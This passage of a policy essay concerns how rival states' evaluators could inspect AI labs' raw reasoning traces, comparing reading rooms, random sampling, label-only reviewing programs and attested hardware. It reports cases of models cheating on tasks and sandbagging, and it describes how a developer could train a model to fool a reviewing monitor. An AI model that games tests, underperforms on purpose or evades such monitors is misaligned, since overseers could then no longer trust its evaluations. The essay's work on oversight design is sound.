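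A day before the memo, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee testimony with a different emphasis. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) accepted that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation but thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She said that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example by making American products harder to use or by diverting resources from finding people who use AI in cyberattacks.

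Toner also warned that concerns about intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information about risks. Companies could disclose such information to the public, to the government or to an outside auditor, depending on how sensitive it was. The testimony lists what they should share:

- results of tests of a model's capabilities and risks
- the goals that the developer trains its models to pursue
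- the developer's reasons for thinking its safety measures sufficient
- data on how far AI is automating the company's own research
- reports from whistleblowers

According to Toner, little of this overlaps with the secrets that competitors want, such as weights, training methods and datasets.

Raw traces are a difficult case for this argument because they are the evidence behind many test results but can also serve as a training dataset. Toner says that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring a trade secret improperly. Toner also opposes forcing companies to disclose anything that would damage their competitiveness. Of the three routes, an auditor working in the company's own offices under a confidentiality agreement probably suits traces best, though Toner had American oversight in mind, not inspectors from a rival state.

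Toner also points out that companies already store their secrets where thieves can reach them, which is true whoever the evaluator is. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and in 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. A fair assessment of the risk would therefore measure how much an evaluator's copy adds to the existing danger of theft from the developer and its suppliers. A copy held by a trustworthy and well-protected institute may add little.

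*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges areas of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It concludes that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI might be suitable for cooperation.

By those standards, raw traces from a leading model are among the riskier things to exchange, since they reveal sensitive information and could improve a rival's model. Methods for reading traces are much safer to share. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. A Chinese institute could use both on Chinese models today. The two sides could also agree on what counts as cheating,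 how many runs to review and how often a reviewer may raise a false alarm, without exchanging any traces. Test questions need more care, because a developer could train on them and a realistic question about cyberattacks or weapons may contain dangerous information.

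## How could an evaluator read reasoning traces without taking them away?

An evaluator can read traces in the developer's offices, or a program can read them and give the evaluator only its verdicts. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let whole teams of outside evaluators work in their offices, under contracts that let the companies redact what the evaluators publish. Rival states would not trust a contract or each other's computers, so they would need stricter designs. There is no public record of anyone using such a design on a leading model's traces.

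### Access by contract

METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw traces through an API, so it could have kept them. OpenAI had to rely on a contract, its right to review METR's post, and METR's security.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Under these terms, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and evaluators may use confidential information only for the agreed work. That rules out training a model on the outputs, although the excerpts don't mention distillation. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

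METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its post for confidential material but not judge its conclusions. METR says the review changed none of those conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's Lucas Sato listed three kinds of redaction for the 2025 GPT-5 report: some longer extracts from reasoning traces, details of OpenAI's checklist, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Readers still had to accept METR's view on sandbagging without seeing all the passages it was based on.

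At OpenAI's request, METR also used only OpenAI models to review the GPT-5 transcripts with visible reasoning in its monitoring experiment. METR doesn't give the reason, but sending the traces to another company's model could have put them on a competitor's computers. A foreign evaluator under the same rule would have to use one of the developer's models to review another, and couldn't be sure that the reviewing model reported everything it found.

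Once the traces are on an evaluator's computers, they are only as safe as those computers. In February 2026, METR said that only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its outputs, and that staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". It said it also checks the backgrounds of new staff and monitors its systems for unauthorised access.

In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An institute known to hold raw traces from several leading developers would probably attract more capable attackers.

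### The Frontier Risk Report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

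The companies still kept two strong protections. Each could redact or anonymise its own information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company had approved the information for the report, it could also withdraw without public notice. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, for example by making it less willing to contest redactions.

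Silent withdrawal would be dangerous in an agreement between rival states. A developer could let the inspectors begin, see which traces interested them, and pull out before the inspectors reported anything. The agreement would have to make any withdrawal public, so that a developer would face consequences for leaving.

### Evaluators inside the developer's offices

Evaluators who work in the developer's offices can see more while keeping less on their own computers. By mid-2026, one METR researcher had spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents.

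In October, Anthropic gave a whole METR team what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, the company lets evaluators study that material and publish their conclusions.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes the terms on which Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR is allowed to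 tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The examples don't include reasoning traces, so it is unclear whether METR could publish long extracts from them.

OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment and cool-off periods. These periods presumably restrict where assessors can work afterwards, which matters because they will remember some of what they read.

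Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December 2026, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI on OpenAI's devices. They can read raw traces from a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it can report which of its requests OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

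Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of their questions is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls, which would be hard to answer without reasoning traces. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also let Apollo publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

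Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the promise, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. A foreign evaluator would probably have to accept even less access, but it doesn't need the source code or training data that OpenAI offers some of its assessors to read traces.

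On-site evaluators may also know much more than they can prove to anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A foreign government would be in the same position unless the agreement let its inspectors brief a few officials in full.

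### Four stricter designs

Each of these designs would let less text leave than an API does, and inspectors could combine them.

| Design | What leaves the building | What the evaluator can conclude | Whom each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on the developer's premises | Notes, memories and an agreed report | Almost anything the full traces support | The evaluator trusts the developer's machines; the developer trusts the readers |
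| Traces sampled by the evaluator | Findings from the sample, or the sampled traces themselves | How common a behaviour is, with a risk of missing rare cases | The evaluator trusts that the full set is genuine; the developer trusts the readers with the sample |
| An agreed program that reads the traces | One label per trace, perhaps with short excerpts | Rates of each behaviour, as accurately as the program can judge | Both trust the program; the evaluator also trusts the developer's machines |
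| Hardware that neither side controls alone | Signed labels | The same rates, with better evidence that the agreed program ran | Both trust the chip's maker and whoever guards the machine |

### Reading on the developer's premises

Inspectors in a closed reading room could study each trace in full but couldn't carry much away. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 6,130 tokens, or about 4,600 words, in Zhang and colleagues' data. Copying one by hand at 20 words a minute would take nearly four hours. Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 traces to improve a capable student model, and copying that many would take about 3,800 hours. An inspector could still remember a clever method and describe it at home. The developer's only real defence against that is to keep its most valuable problems out of the test.

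At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 15 working weeks to read 2,000 such traces, so the inspectors would want an AI reviewer in the room. They could bring one, because DeepSeek and other developers publish model weights that can run on a machine with no outside connection. A Chinese team could then use a reviewer it knew well without sending any traces to China.

A rival developer might rig the machines to show traces from a weaker model, or to record the inspectors' searches and learn what worried them. Inspectors could protect their searches by bringing their own computers and leaving them behind for the developer to destroy. The developer would then worry about hidden transmitters, so the room would have to block radio signals. These measures would not prove that the traces came from the declared model, so the inspectors would still have to watch reruns or find some other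 check.

### Traces sampled by the evaluator

Inspectors can read fewer traces if they choose which ones, but the developer has to commit to the full set first. It runs all the tasks and gives the inspectors a hash of every trace, so that any later change would show. The inspectors then draw trace numbers at random, the developer shows them those traces, and they check each one against its hash. The developer can't clean up a trace after learning it was picked, though it could have cleaned up all of them beforehand.

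Suppose the inspectors draw 200 of 2,000 traces at random. If 100 of the 2,000 contain cheating, the inspectors are practically certain to find some. If only 20 do, there is a 12% chance that the sample contains none, and if only three do, the chance is 73%. Random sampling is therefore good at finding common behaviour but can easily miss a rare attempt at sabotage. The inspectors can improve their odds by deliberately choosing some traces that look suspicious, such as those where the model unexpectedly failed an easy task.

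The developer would be wise to show even the sample only in the reading room. If the inspectors took home 200 complete traces from each evaluation, after five evaluations they would have the 1,000 that Muennighoff and colleagues needed.

### An agreed program that releases only verdicts

A program could read all 2,000 traces without showing them to any inspector. The two sides would agree on a reviewing model and a short list of labels, and run the program on a machine at the developer's site. It might give each trace one of eight labels:

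- ordinary attempt
- cheating
- considered cheating but refrained
- deliberate failure
- suspected a test
- refusal
- faulty task
- unclear

The 2,000 traces contain about 12.3 million tokens (2,000 × 6,130). Labeling each trace with one of eight labels takes three bits, so the labels total 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, about as much as 120 words of text. If the evaluator can also take away 200 excerpts of 100 tokens each, that adds 20,000 tokens, or 0.16% of the text.

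These figures measure how much text leaves with the evaluator, but not how useful that text would be for distillation. A single excerpt could reveal the idea that made a hard problem solvable. But short excerpts usually lose the connections between steps, which seemed to matter most for training the student model in Li and colleagues' experiments.

The evaluator needs some excerpts because reviewing programs make mistakes. METR's staff confirmed only 14 of the 27 runs that its automated reviewer had flagged for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Suppose a program catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the other traces, and it flags 140 of the 2,000, or 7%. The evaluator can estimate the true rate of cheating as

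(flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (7% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2.7%

That is about 53 traces, and only about 43 of the 140 flags would be correct. The estimate is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 7% on this model, all 140 flags could be false alarms. With 200 excerpts, a person could check every flagged trace and 60 unflagged ones.

The developer might fear that the evaluator had designed the program to smuggle text out by encoding it in the labels, but 750 bytes of labels per evaluation wouldn't carry much. At four characters a token, one trace has about 24,500 characters, so smuggling it out would take 33 evaluations, or fewer with compression. Excerpts could carry far more, so the developer would want to read each one before releasing it. The evaluator should at least learn how many excerpts the developer blocked, because blocking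 half of those flagged would look suspicious.

The evaluator might worry that the developer has learned to fool the program. A developer that knows the reviewer's instructions can run the program privately and train its model until the labels look good, even if the model still cheats. A plausible excuse in a trace might also mislead the reviewer.

Keeping the instructions secret until the day of the test would make this harder. The developer then couldn't check them for leaks in advance, but it could inspect the small piece of code that limits the output to eight labels, and that limit holds whatever the instructions are. The evaluator could also mix in traces from an open model with known misbehaviour, to see whether the program still caught it.

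### Hardware that neither side controls alone

If the developer owns the machine, the evaluator can't be sure that the agreed program ran. Attested hardware would help because it signs a statement of what software it is running. Some attested chips can also encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Both sides would inspect the program beforehand. The developer would encrypt its traces, the evaluator would encrypt its instructions for the reviewer, and each would release its key only after the chip had confirmed that it was running the agreed program. The program would then sign its labels and erase everything else.

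This design can also keep the test questions secret. In the other three, the developer normally runs the model and sees every question, so it could train on them before the next inspection. The evaluator would therefore have to write new questions each time.

With secure hardware, the evaluator could encrypt the questions too, but the model under test would then have to run inside the protected machine along with the reviewer. That is a much larger job, because a leading model needs many chips, and the hardware would have to protect every chip and the connections between them.

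OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data, has tried this kind of two-way secrecy with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The trial was a proof of concept that used non-sensitive material. It suggests that the procedure can work, but it is weak evidence that the procedure would protect a leading model's traces from a hostile state.

If such a state had the machine in its own building, it could attack it in ways an ordinary customer can't, by opening the case, tapping the wiring or probing the chips. The two sides could instead put the machine in a third country, in a room that opens only when both are present. But a developer that refuses to send its weights abroad might well refuse even if they were encrypted. The machine would then have to stay on the developer's site, behind the inspectors' seals and cameras.

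Since each side might distrust the other country's chips, the two could run the reviewing program on two machines, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips, and compare the labels. If the labels differed on more than a few borderline traces, both sides would know that something was wrong, so tampering with one machine would not be enough to hide a false verdict. But both machines would have to decrypt the traces, and either could copy them if it had been tampered with. The developer could reduce that risk by keeping both machines in its building and destroying their storage afterwards.

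The two sides could first rehearse on open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Those models' traces need no protection, so each side could try to cheat by rigging a machine or smuggling out text. Afterwards, both could read the complete traces and count what the program and the sampling had missed.
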